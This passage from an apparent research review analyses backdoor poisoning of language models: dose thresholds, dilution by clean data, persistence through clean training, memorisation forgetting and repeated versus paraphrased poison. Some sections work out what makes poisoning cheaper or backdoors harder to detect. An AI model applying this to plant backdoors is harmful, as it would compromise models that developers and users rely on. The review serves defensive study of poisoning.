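and it gives about 32 poisoned examples for an ASR of 80% at n = 1,000 and about 37 at n = 100,000. This disagrees with the same paper's text, which puts the threshold between 50 and 90. At 50 examples in a dataset of 1,000, the formula already predicts an ASR of 97%. Souly and colleagues report an average error of under one percentage point for this fit, which seems impossible if the text is right.

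Rounding may explain the gap. The paper gives the constant as 0.9, which could be rounded from anything between 0.85 and 0.95. Over that interval, the threshold the formula predicts for 1,000 examples varies from about 20 to 65. A value of 0.94 gives doses of about 54 and 63, inside the measured range.

The Llama formula has problems too. It can never predict an ASR above 86%, yet one of the Llama models Souly and colleagues tested, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, reached 96%. Their method also required the chosen equation to include the dataset size, n, so its presence alone is not evidence that clean data matters. Yet the formula they chose for Pythia leaves n out. Three dataset sizes are also too few to distinguish a double logarithm from, say, a slow power law.

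Within the tested range, the fits show that a hundredfold increase in clean data changes the dose by perhaps 10 to 20%. The Llama formula gives a dose of 39 for a trillion examples, but the experiments don't support extrapolating the fits to pretraining.

### Inserted text in a larger corpus

The strongest evidence for dilution comes from the *Hubble* models. In the main runs, the researchers trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with the same inserted texts in both corpora. These texts made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger. A batch of 1,024 sequences contained an average of 17 insertions in the shorter runs, which lasted 48,000 updates, and 3.4 in the longer runs, which lasted 238,500.

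For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus had memorised less on nearly all the tests. The table shows the spacing between copies and how well the researchers could distinguish inserted passages of little-read books from passages they had left out, after 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a random inserted passage than to a random left-out one, so guessing would score 50%.

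| Copies | Average gap, 100 billion tokens | Average gap, 500 billion tokens | Score, 1-billion model, 500 billion tokens | Score, 8-billion model, 500 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | – | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | 12,000 updates | about 60,000 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 3,000 | about 15,000 | 55% | 73% |
| 64 | 750 | about 3,700 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 256 | about 190 | about 930 | 99.9% | 100% |

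In the larger corpus, 4 copies left almost no detectable trace, even in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the smaller corpus, 4 copies clearly raised the likelihood that a model of that size assigned to Wikipedia passages. After 16 copies of an invented biography, the model could almost always supply a missing detail when given the rest of the text. These tests differ from the score in the table, so the numbers cannot be compared directly.

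*Hubble* concludes that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, the same percentage view that the 72-model experiment overturned for backdoors. Its results show a weaker claim, that a larger corpus weakens memorisation. If only relative frequency mattered, a text with 20 copies in 500 billion tokens would be memorised exactly as well as one with 4 copies in 100 billion. The copy counts in *Hubble* rise by factors of four, so comparing 16 copies in the larger corpus with 4 in the smaller would come close to this test.

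When a text has few copies, a larger corpus also adds much more clean training after the last one. A single copy placed at random is followed on average by half the run, or about 24,000 updates in the shorter run and 119,000 in the longer. With 256 copies, the clean training after the last copy averages under 1,000 updates even in the longer run, so the larger corpus mainly spaces the copies further apart. Much of the dilution effect for rare texts may therefore come from forgetting after the last copy rather than from clean data between copies.

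### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but worked once the researchers added clean ones. In the main experiment, they instructed a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 to answer in German. In reply to prompts that contained a certain name, the copy wrote lists of numbers with no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ordinary questions.

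The model never answered in German. With 100,000 added number lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the trigger name and on none of the others. Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in the same kind of experiment.

Several controls support the claim that the clean data caused this. Adding examples also adds training steps, so the researchers trained Qwen on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, and it still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in each of nine settings. They controlled for training steps only with the largest mixture, so it is less certain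 how much of the rise at smaller amounts of clean data came from the extra steps.

The kind of clean data mattered as much as the amount. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. A test with a small image classifier gave the same result. The researchers trained it to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried a white patch, then tested the patch on other digits. The patch worked on 9.8% of these. Adding 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits of the other kinds instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

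The explanation they propose is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The trigger always appears together with the training task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the model could link the behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task. The researchers express this in a formula for the share of the behaviour that the model shows after the trigger:

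L = 1 / (1 + k / P + k / (a + q × C))

P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data of the same kind. The constants k and a describe how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the trigger and to the task. The values 1,500 and 50 are illustrative.

With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the formula gives a share of 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 clean examples, 73% with 20,000 and 76% with 100,000. P caps the share at 77%. If q is 0, the share stays at 3% however much clean data there is.

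The formula can also be solved for the number of poisoned examples required. For the model to show half of the behaviour, it needs about 5,600 poisoned examples alongside 2,000 clean ones, 1,760 alongside 10,000, 1,520 alongside 100,000, and 1,500 with unlimited clean data. The number falls steeply at first, then levels off because more clean data no longer adds contrast the model can use. A near-constant number of poisoned examples could therefore be the flat part of the same curve.

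This would also fit the GPT-3.5-turbo results. Even the smallest dataset there contained over 800 clean questions of the same kind as the poisoned ones, so the model may have had little left to learn from more clean questions. But the formula leaves out forgetting, so it can't predict when dilution begins to weaken the backdoor.

In practice too, adding clean data strengthens the backdoor only up to a point. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour at all. More clean data began to weaken the backdoor once the average batch of 128 examples held less than one poisoned example, which is a poisoning rate below about 0.8%. Poisoned documents in pretraining are far rarer. In the largest run of the 72-model experiment, with 250 poisoned documents, only about one batch in 500 would contain one if the batches were as large as Pythia's.

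All the language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models, mostly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, most runs learned the German behaviour and then lost it in later epochs. They did not test pretraining.

### Explanations that could reconcile the results

Ordinary poisoned documents show the model exactly what to do after the trigger, whereas the behaviour in the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning* never appeared openly in the training data. The image classifier results suggest that this difference matters. On digits from 0 to 4, the kind the classifier had seen with the patch, the patch almost always worked with or without clean data. Clean data made a difference only for digits that the researchers had never poisoned. Contrast with clean data may therefore matter mainly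 for whether a backdoor spreads to new kinds of prompts. Poisoned pretraining documents would need less of it, because Souly and colleagues placed the trigger in many kinds of text, and the trigger was the main thing these documents had in common.

Saturation explains some of the disagreement between the backdoor results and *Hubble*. Above a certain dose, a backdoor works almost every time, so a moderate loss of strength barely changes its success rate. The Llama formula levels off this way, and so do the *Hubble* scores, which are close to 100% for 256 copies even in the larger corpus. But saturation cannot explain all of the disagreement, because in the fit the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR also hardly changes.

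A second difference is that all the poisoned documents teach one rule, so their closest match in *Hubble* is a text with 256 copies, whereas most *Hubble* texts appear only a few times. Making the corpus five times larger widens the gaps between 256 copies from about 190 to 930 updates, and the toy model's retention of one exposure across a gap falls from 48% to 32%. For a text with 4 copies, the gaps widen from 12,000 to 60,000 updates, and retention falls from 6% to nothing. Logarithmic forgetting would therefore produce mild dilution for backdoors and severe dilution for rare texts, even if backdoors had no special property.

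A rare trigger might add to this protection because it seldom appears in clean text, though the evidence is indirect. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, nearly 100,000 clean questions trained the model to answer in English, and the backdoor still worked, presumably because none of them contained the trigger. A direct test would insert both a passage and a backdoor into the same runs at several corpus sizes.

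Increasing model size along with the data probably also helps offset dilution. In the *Hubble* table, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a score of 73% with 16 copies, while the 1-billion-parameter model, about a seventh the size, needed 64. In the 72-model experiment, parameters and clean data both grew about twentyfold, so this effect could offset a good deal of the dilution. The runs on half and double the usual data show that model size is not the only factor, but their steps were too coarse to reveal a moderate contribution from it.

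These differences affect how well a recommendation in *Hubble* works. It suggests diluting sensitive text by training on a larger corpus, which may protect a password or private letter that appears once or twice but offers little protection against a backdoor. In the Llama fit, a hundred times as much clean data raised the number of poisoned examples needed by only a few. Testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could also mislead developers, because its examples may produce a backdoor only when mixed with the rest of the training data.

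## Clean pretraining after the last poisoned document

Clean pretraining slowly weakens a backdoor a model has already learned. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, up to a few thousand clean updates lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without removing the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning of a chat model, however, removed a backdoor almost completely.

Long clean stretches are unusual when poisoned documents are spread randomly through the training data. They become more likely if a developer trains on less trusted sources first, or stops using a poisoned source partway through the run.

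### Three backdoors that faded differently

In a follow-up to their density and frequency experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on each of three mixtures of poisoned and clean data until ASR levelled off at almost 100%. They then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 updates.

ASR fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds, and two of the curves crossed. Of those two backdoors, the one that faded faster at first was stronger after 3,000 updates. The researchers suspect that a single number cannot describe persistence, and they do not generalize from three cases.

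One possible reason for the crossing is that ASR is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength once it is close to 100%. If strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that the backdoor fires, a strength of 4 gives an ASR of 98% and a strength of 6 gives 99.8%, a difference that is hard to detect with a few hundred prompts. If the stronger backdoor then loses 1.4 units with every tenfold increase in clean updates and the weaker one loses 0.6, the stronger one has the higher ASR after 100 updates (96% against 94%) but the lower ASR after 3,000 (76% against 87%).

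The three mixtures may also have delivered different amounts of poison by the time ASR levelled off. A cleaner comparison would match the backdoors on a measure that keeps rising after that, such as the probability the model gives to a German continuation.

### The last 995 updates of a run

In a second test, Souly and colleagues took the Pythia checkpoint from update 142,000 and trained it on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean text for the remaining 995 updates of the original schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. They conclude that even five poisoned batches out of 143,000 can produce a partly successful attack.

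The clean stretch was only 0.7% of the run, however, and it came when the learning rate was lowest and models forget most slowly. Under a logarithmic law, ASR drops by the same amount with each tenfold increase in updates. Going from 1 update to 1,000 covers three such increases and going on to 100,000 adds two more, so three fifths of the total decline would happen in the first 1% of the updates.

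The table extends invented results to 100,000 updates under three laws. Each law starts at an ASR of 100% and gives the same value after 1,000 updates.

| ASR after 1,000 clean updates | After 100,000, logarithmic law | After 100,000, power law | After 100,000, constant percentage loss per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 75% | 76% | 0% |
| 70% | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| 55% | 25% | 37% | 0% |
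| 40% | 0% | 22% | 0% |

A 995-update experiment can easily rule out a constant percentage loss, which would leave ASR nearly unchanged for the first hundred updates. It can't distinguish a logarithmic decline from a power-law one, because for a backdoor whose ASR falls to 70%, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point in the first 1,000 updates.

Both could also be wrong over a longer period. If strength, rather than ASR, falls logarithmically, a backdoor that starts at a strength of 4 and loses 1 unit per tenfold increase in updates has an ASR of 73% after 1,000 updates and 27% after 100,000. Extrapolating its ASR logarithmically from the first 1,000 updates would predict 56% after 100,000. A higher learning rate would also speed up the decline, and most of a pretraining run uses a higher rate than its last 1%. But if each exposure leaves a permanent trace, the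 decline would eventually stop.

Pythia's published checkpoints would allow a direct test. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the checkpoint from update 35,000, and training from there on clean data to the end of the original schedule would take 108,000 updates.

### The backdoor becomes more precise as it weakens

Near-trigger accuracy (NTA), which the poisoned batches had lowered, recovered early in this clean training, while ASR was still falling slowly.

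Clean text may correct these false alarms directly, because it contains many unusual phrases followed by ordinary English but never the exact trigger. Uniform fading of the backdoor would produce the same pattern, though. Suppose the backdoor's strength is 4 after the trigger and −2 after a similar phrase, so that it fires on 98% of prompts with the trigger and 12% of prompts with the similar phrase. If both strengths fall by 2, those rates drop to 88% and 2%. NTA rises from 88% to 98%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the difference between the two phrases.

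A higher NTA makes the backdoor harder to find. Suppose a tester tries 50 phrases that resemble the trigger. If NTA is 90%, the chance that at least one of them sets off the backdoor is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. If NTA is 99.9%, the chance is about 5%.

Testing checkpoints saved during the run would help only if NTA drops at some point, and with scattered poison it may not. NTA dropped after batches made entirely of poison, but when Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned sequences with clean ones, the backdoor was precise from the start. Ordinary benchmarks can't replace this testing, because the model with five poisoned batches and 995 clean updates scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight standard tests they tried.

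A low ASR at the end of pretraining doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In the agent models that Hu and colleagues poisoned, ASR was low at that point and rose only after clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format.

### Why clean text puts little pressure on a backdoor

Training corrects a model's prediction errors, and a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on text without the trigger. Training can therefore lower the clean loss (the prediction error on ordinary text) without raising the backdoor loss (the error on the poisoned behaviour).

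*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean loss and the backdoor loss while fine-tuning image classifiers that carried four kinds of backdoor. Even with all the available clean data, fine-tuning on the clean loss alone did not move the weights out of the region where the backdoor loss was low. Pushing the weights away from their starting point weakened the backdoors, and the classifiers kept their normal accuracy.

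*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022), however, proved that if the loss is strongly convex, enough clean training removes a backdoor, and a higher learning rate removes it faster. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, which clean training reaches wherever it starts. A neural network's loss has many low points, including some where the backdoor still works, and nothing in the clean loss pushes the model out of those.

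The prediction about learning rates seems to hold for neural networks. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) put backdoors into models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words, then fine-tuned one on clean data for 25 epochs. At learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, the backdoor still fired on at least 99 of 100 test prompts. At 0.0001, the attack success rate fell to 33% without weight decay, 69% with a weight decay of 0.01, and 0% with 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. According to the paper, the backdoor eroded only with strong regularisation, meaning high weight decay. But the drop to 33% without any weight decay suggests that the high learning rate caused much of the erosion.

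Weight decay is one pressure on a backdoor that does not depend on the text at all. The AdamW optimiser multiplies each weight at every update by

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that clean text never adjusts shrinks by about 1% in 1,000 updates, 10% in 10,000 and 63% in 100,000. This shrinkage would have little effect in the Pythia experiments but could matter over a full pretraining run, at least for any part of a backdoor stored in such weights.

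### Fine-tuning that erased the backdoor

In some of their Llama fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start. The clean data that followed almost completely removed the backdoor. After about 100,000 examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The same backdoor survived in a dataset of 100,000 examples when the poison was shuffled through it. The difference is how much clean training follows the last poisoned example. When 100 poisoned examples are shuffled among 100,000, about 1,000 clean examples follow the last one on average, or 31 updates. When the poison comes at the start, about a hundred times as many follow.

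It is unclear how many updates that stretch took. The caption to this result equates 100,000 examples with "32k steps", but the paper gives a batch size of 32 for these runs, which makes about 3,100 updates. The caption may have a misplaced decimal point, since 32,000 updates would mean batches of only about three examples. If the caption is right, the backdoor faded roughly ten times more slowly per update than the smaller figure implies.

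If the estimate of 3,100 is right, the Llama backdoor disappeared in about as many updates as the Pythia backdoors survived. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The Pythia models had trained on far more poisoned sequences, and Llama trained at a constant learning rate on much narrower text.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) extended the clean fine-tuning of a backdoored 7-billion-parameter agent, using the same learning rate as the Llama runs. More training on the same corpus lowered ASR further but did not eliminate the backdoor. A model makes fewer errors on a corpus it has already seen, so the gradients shrink and the weights move less. The Llama run used each example only once, which may have kept the weights moving.

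These experiments don't show how many extra poisoned documents an attacker needs to offset a given amount of later clean pretraining. In the Llama run, no number the researchers tried was enough. In the Pythia experiments, they tested persistence only for backdoors that already worked almost every time. Measuring the required number would mean training models on many different numbers of poisoned documents, giving each the same amount of clean pretraining afterward, and finding the smallest number that still leaves a working backdoor.

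### Forgetting of memorised examples

Research on privacy had raised the same question earlier, because a model that forgets its training examples leaks less about them. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, planted random sequences, known as canaries, in the training data of several models and tracked how easily an attacker could identify them. Their measure for language and speech models was

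exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the real one)

where the rank comes from sorting all possible canaries by how well the model predicts them. An exposure of 10 puts the real canary in about the top thousandth, and pure guessing gives about 1.

In a speech-recognition model trained on 20 copies of each canary, the canaries had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers removed them from the training data. Their exposure fell to 5.6 over the next 10,000 updates and to about 2 over another 40,000. In a 110-million-parameter language model, canaries planted in a single batch reached an exposure of only about 2 and fell to the level of random guessing within 10,000 updates.

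Models forgot repeated examples more slowly, and image classifiers were also slower to forget unusual ones. Poisoned documents are unusual texts that repeat one rule, so these results suggest that backdoors should outlast most memorised text.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute forgetting to the random choice of training data. In a small network, an attacker who knew the exact data and batch order could still detect an example long after the model had trained on it. This explanation concerns what an observer can infer from the weights, and it does not carry over to backdoors, which have to change what the model writes. Knowing the batch order would not restore a behaviour that later updates had weakened.

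They also showed that a model can remember an example forever. In a clustering problem they constructed, a single unusual data point decided which groups the algorithm merged, and adding more data did not reverse the choice. Clustering, like neural-network training, has many local minima. The example shows that permanent traces are possible in such a setting, but not that language models have them.

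*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) isolated the effect of position in fine-tuning. Its models trained on each canary eight times, with the same spacing and a constant learning rate, either early, in the middle or late in the run. Median exposure at the end of the run was 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 respectively. The typical early canary therefore ranked in the top thirteenth of the candidates, and the typical late one in the top ten-thousandth. Early canaries left a weak trace that was still above chance.

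Another experiment in the study varied the gap between a canary's appearances while keeping the timing of the last appearances fixed. Canaries that appeared every 125 updates ended with higher exposure than those that appeared every 16. How much a model retains after clean training may therefore depend on how the earlier appearances were spaced, as the three Pythia mixtures also suggest. However, the learning rate was falling in this experiment, so the wider gap also meant that the first appearances came at a higher learning rate.

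Measurements taken only at the end of a run can miss such fading. In the mid-training experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect, yet the final model showed only a small difference between early and late documents. A weak backdoor in a finished model could similarly have never fully formed, or it could have been strong earlier and faded. Distinguishing the two requires checkpoints from during the run.

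## Repeating the same poisoned documents versus adding new ones

Training on the same document several times makes a model better at reproducing it, but training on several different documents generalises better to new prompts. A backdoor has to work on new prompts, so repeating a poisoned document probably strengthens it less than adding a new one. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how models learn facts and memorise text, because few backdoor experiments have varied how often documents are repeated.

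In the 72-model experiment, the models saw each poisoned document only once. If repeats counted as much as new documents, 50 documents seen five times each would work as well as 250 seen once. If repeats had no effect, an attacker would need the same number of different documents no matter how often the model saw each one.

### Recall of the exact text

Privacy researchers studied repetition early on, because a model that reproduces its training data can leak personal information. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated 100-character passages from their training data word for word. On average, the models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

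The increase is so steep partly because an exact match requires every token to be correct. If extra exposures make each token of a 25-token passage 3% more probable, the whole passage becomes about twice as probable. A backdoor that only has to change the language of an answer doesn't need an exact match, so its success may not rise as steeply.

Kandpal and colleagues also followed the smallest model over several epochs. Doubling the number of epochs made it reproduce passages about three times as often, whether a passage had one copy in the data or many. Doubling the number of copies adds the same number of exposures but, if the tenfold comparison follows a power law, multiplies the rate by about eight. One reason for the difference may be that an extra epoch also repeats all the other text. Another may be that the researchers did not insert the copies themselves, and text that appears on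 many web pages, such as quotes and advertisements, may be easier to memorise than text that appears once.

Developers usually remove identical documents before training. In the same study, a model trained on data without duplicated passages reproduced about 20 times less of its training text than a model trained on the original data. Removing duplicates would also reduce identical copies of a poisoned document to one. The remaining repetition comes mainly from the developer's own choices, such as training for several epochs.

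### Ten copies or ten paraphrases

Chang and colleagues compared ten copies of a passage with ten paraphrases in their experiment with invented facts. The copies produced larger gains on all three kinds of probe, even those that reworded the sentences or combined several facts, but these gains faded faster. About 1,000 updates after the last exposure, the copies and paraphrases had reached a similar level.

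The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model. A higher number means faster forgetting. The first number in each pair is for copies and the second is for paraphrases.

| Kind of probe | After about 170 billion tokens | After about 500 billion tokens | After about 1.5 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence from the passage | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
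| Reworded sentence | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Several facts combined | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

Copies faded faster than paraphrases in seven of the nine comparisons, paraphrases faded faster in one, and the two tied in one. Extrapolating these trends, paraphrases would pull ahead in most cases with more training. However, in the experiment with ten later facts, described earlier, a fact survived almost equally well whether the model had learned it from repeated statements or from varied examples.

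After ten copies, the models did clearly better on the original sentences than on reworded ones, but this gap almost disappeared after ten paraphrases. Chang and colleagues suggest that seeing the same text at short intervals pushes a model towards reproducing what it has memorised instead of generalising from it. Repeated poisoned documents may therefore look more effective than they are if researchers test the trigger only in the contexts where it appeared in those documents.

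### When repetition overfits

A model can also see the same text too often. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on 36 new documents, a mix of computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They included the documents in every batch for 100 updates, alongside ordinary pretraining text. They tested the models on facts stated in the documents and on inferences that the documents supported but did not state.

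In a smaller test with six documents and batches of 64 sequences, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the original wording improved on the inference questions for about 20 exposures, then its performance levelled off and collapsed. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits the exact training texts so closely that it gets worse at related questions. When they alternated the originals with nine paraphrases of each, the model kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrases helped only models of 7 billion parameters or more, and slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model.

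Poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining run are unlikely to cause a collapse like this. The documents in the study averaged about 5,900 tokens, so six typical ones would take up around 13% of each batch, and they were repeated at every update. In the 72-model experiment, by contrast, 250 documents made up at most 0.0035% of the training tokens in the standard runs. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs comes closer to the conditions in which the collapse occurred, although a typical five epochs is still well short of 20 exposures.

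The advantage of paraphrases shrank as the batches grew. At 256 sequences per batch, models trained on the originals did nearly as well on the inference questions as those trained on paraphrases, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did better on factual questions with the originals. Lee and colleagues then resumed a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining run with batches of 1,024 sequences. Paraphrases brought no consistent benefit there either. The correct answers to the factual probes had an average log probability of −10.00 after training on originals and −10.33 after training on paraphrases.

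Lee and colleagues use this dependence on batch size to explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that paraphrasing biographies raised the recall of facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, while Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases helped less than copies. The first study used batches of about 49,000 tokens (96 sequences of 512 tokens), and the second used batches of about 4.2 million. Lee and colleagues argue that a large batch contains enough other text to prevent overfitting, so paraphrases add little.

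This explanation fits their own results but may be incomplete. Chang and colleagues left 100 updates between exposures, while Lee and colleagues left none, and the ordinary training in those gaps could also prevent overfitting. The results also disagree less than they seem to, because paraphrases produced smaller gains that lasted longer. In pretraining, batches are large and scattered poisoned documents are far apart, so exact repeats should cause little overfitting. Varying the poisoned documents probably matters more in fine-tuning, where batches are small.

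Paraphrases change the wording of a document but keep its structure and point of view. Lee and colleagues also tested blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that explained the same content in other ways, keeping the number of tokens on each topic constant. The table gives results from the resumed pretraining run.

| Training text | Log probability of factual answers | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct |
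| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before the additional training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Other explanations only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that never saw the originals gave the correct words a lower probability than the model that trained on them, but it answered more multiple-choice questions correctly. ASR is closer to multiple-choice accuracy, since it depends on whether the model acts on what it has learned. The benefit of other explanations was small in the 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size, so new documents may have a larger advantage over repeated ones in larger models.

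### Learning to respond to new prompts

*Octen-WebGR*, the study of search queries and web pages, gives the clearest comparison between repeating examples and adding new ones. One of its experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model on 32 million pages with two queries for each page. The experiment varied how often each query–page pair appeared in training and measured how much the log probability of the right page rose.

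| Exposures per pair | Total gain in log probability | Gain per exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 5.39 | 0.34 |

Eight times as many exposures produced 3.6 times the gain, so the gain grew roughly as the number of exposures to the power 0.6. The gain probably fell short of proportional growth partly because the run with 16 exposures lasted eight times as long, which gave the model more time to forget the early ones.

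Those repeats greatly improved recall of the trained pairs. The model ranked the right page first for 20.5% of trained queries after two exposures and 67.4% after 16, which is more than a 14-billion-parameter model achieved after two. But its accuracy on unseen queries for the same pages fell from 17.9% to 14.5%, barely above the 13.7% it had before training on them.

The researchers then compared the two approaches at an equal number of exposures. They took 3.8 million pages that had at least 16 different queries and gave each page 16 training examples at the same positions in the run. One version repeated two queries per page eight times each, and the other used 16 different queries per page. On 2,597 unseen queries, accuracy rose from 12.0% before training to 18.6% with repeated queries and 30.6% with different ones. The improvement was almost three times as large with different queries.

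Most of the advantage came from unseen queries that resembled one of the page's 16 training queries. These made up 77% of the test, and accuracy on them was 13.5 percentage points higher with varied training. On the remaining queries, which had unfamiliar wording, varied training raised accuracy by 7.2 points, from 6.8% to 14.0%.

This is a good comparison for backdoors in that the model has to give the same response to many different inputs. But a simple trigger is the same in every prompt, whereas two queries for one page may have no words in common, so a model can learn to rely on the trigger from fewer contexts than it needs to recognise a page. If there are very few documents, however, they may share other features, and the model could link the behaviour to one of those instead. Repeating the same documents would not resolve this ambiguity.

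### Several passes over the whole dataset

When a developer trains for several epochs, the clean documents repeat along with the poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate stays the same. Each extra epoch exposes the model to the poisoned documents again but also gives it more time to forget the earlier exposures.

The toy model from earlier sections can show how these effects balance. Suppose one pass over the training data takes 10,000 updates, the poisoned documents are evenly spaced, and each repeat teaches as much as a new document would. The last column uses the version of the toy model in which every exposure leaves a permanent trace of at least 0.1 units.

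| Passes | Exposures needed, no permanent trace | Distinct documents needed, no permanent trace | Distinct documents needed, permanent trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 111 |
| 2 | 182 | 91 | 71 |
| 5 | 454 | 91 | 34 |
| 10 | 908 | 91 | 19 |

If exposures leave no permanent trace, the second pass reduces the number of poisoned documents needed by about a fifth, and later passes reduce it no further. The effect of an exposure disappears completely after about 22,000 updates in this model, so only about the last two passes still have an effect when training ends. If exposures do leave a permanent trace, every pass adds to it and the number keeps falling. An experiment that varied only the number of epochs could therefore also help show whether backdoors leave a lasting trace.

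The reduction is probably smaller in both cases if the model learns less from a repeat than from a new document. If the gain from repeats followed the 0.6 power seen in *Octen-WebGR*, a document seen five times would have about the same effect as 2.6 documents seen once. A backdoor that needs 200 documents seen once would then need about 76 seen five times, rather than the 40 it would need if repeats worked as well as new documents. However, clean text that the model has already seen changes the weights less, so the later passes may erase less of the backdoor.

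### Repetition across a whole corpus

Two 2026 studies of repetition at the scale of a pretraining corpus measured how well a model predicts ordinary text it has not seen. This measure reflects the model's general ability but is not direct evidence about backdoors.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data in which a tenth of the tokens came from a small pool of repeated documents. They shrank the pool as they increased the number of repeats, which kept the total amount of repeated text constant. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1 to 4% higher than without repetition. The largest model did worst at about 155 repeats, where its loss matched that of a model trained without repetition using two thirds of the compute. The smallest model did worst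 at about 1,400 repeats.

Poisoned documents would make up a far smaller share of training data than the repeated text in these experiments. The 250 documents in the 72-model experiment contain 420,000 tokens, and they would have to be repeated about 62,000 times to fill a tenth of the largest model's training data. If each appeared five times, they would make up 0.0008% of it. A developer watching the loss on ordinary text would therefore see no sign that the model was training on the same poisoned documents repeatedly.

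Repetition can also help when the repeated text is scarce and useful. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of repeats of code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical writing from one to seven. The repeats replaced general web text, so the length of the run did not change. Models predicted new mathematical text best after about five repeats, and the best number was lower for the other three. The best number hardly depended on the amount of unique text, and it rose slightly with model size when the training data grew in proportion to the model.

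Larger models in the first study reached their worst point after fewer repeats, which seems to conflict with this. Li and colleagues attribute earlier warnings about large models to studies that kept the amount of training data fixed as models grew. But Chudnovsky and colleagues also increased the data in proportion to model size, so this cannot explain the difference. The results more likely differ because Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the damage when repeats displace fresh text of the same kind, while Li and colleagues measured the benefit of seeing more of a scarce kind of text.

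The developer decides how many times the model sees a poisoned document in one of these sources. If the developer repeats a source five times, the model sees each of its poisoned documents five times, whether or not the fifth pass still helps the model with new mathematical text.

The best number of repeats was higher for more predictable text, with a correlation of −0.94 between that number and the lowest loss the models reached. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which repetition teaches more of the real pattern in the data but also causes more fitting to random noise. The noisier the data, the sooner the harm from fitting noise outweighs the benefit of learning the pattern.

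This suggests that repetition might work differently for different backdoors. In the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues, each document contains its own random tokens. The only pattern that carries over between documents is that gibberish follows the trigger, so training on one document repeatedly may mostly teach the model that document's string. A backdoor with a single fixed response has much less noise to fit, so using repeats instead of new documents might weaken it less. Neither group tested this.

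### Backdoor experiments with several epochs

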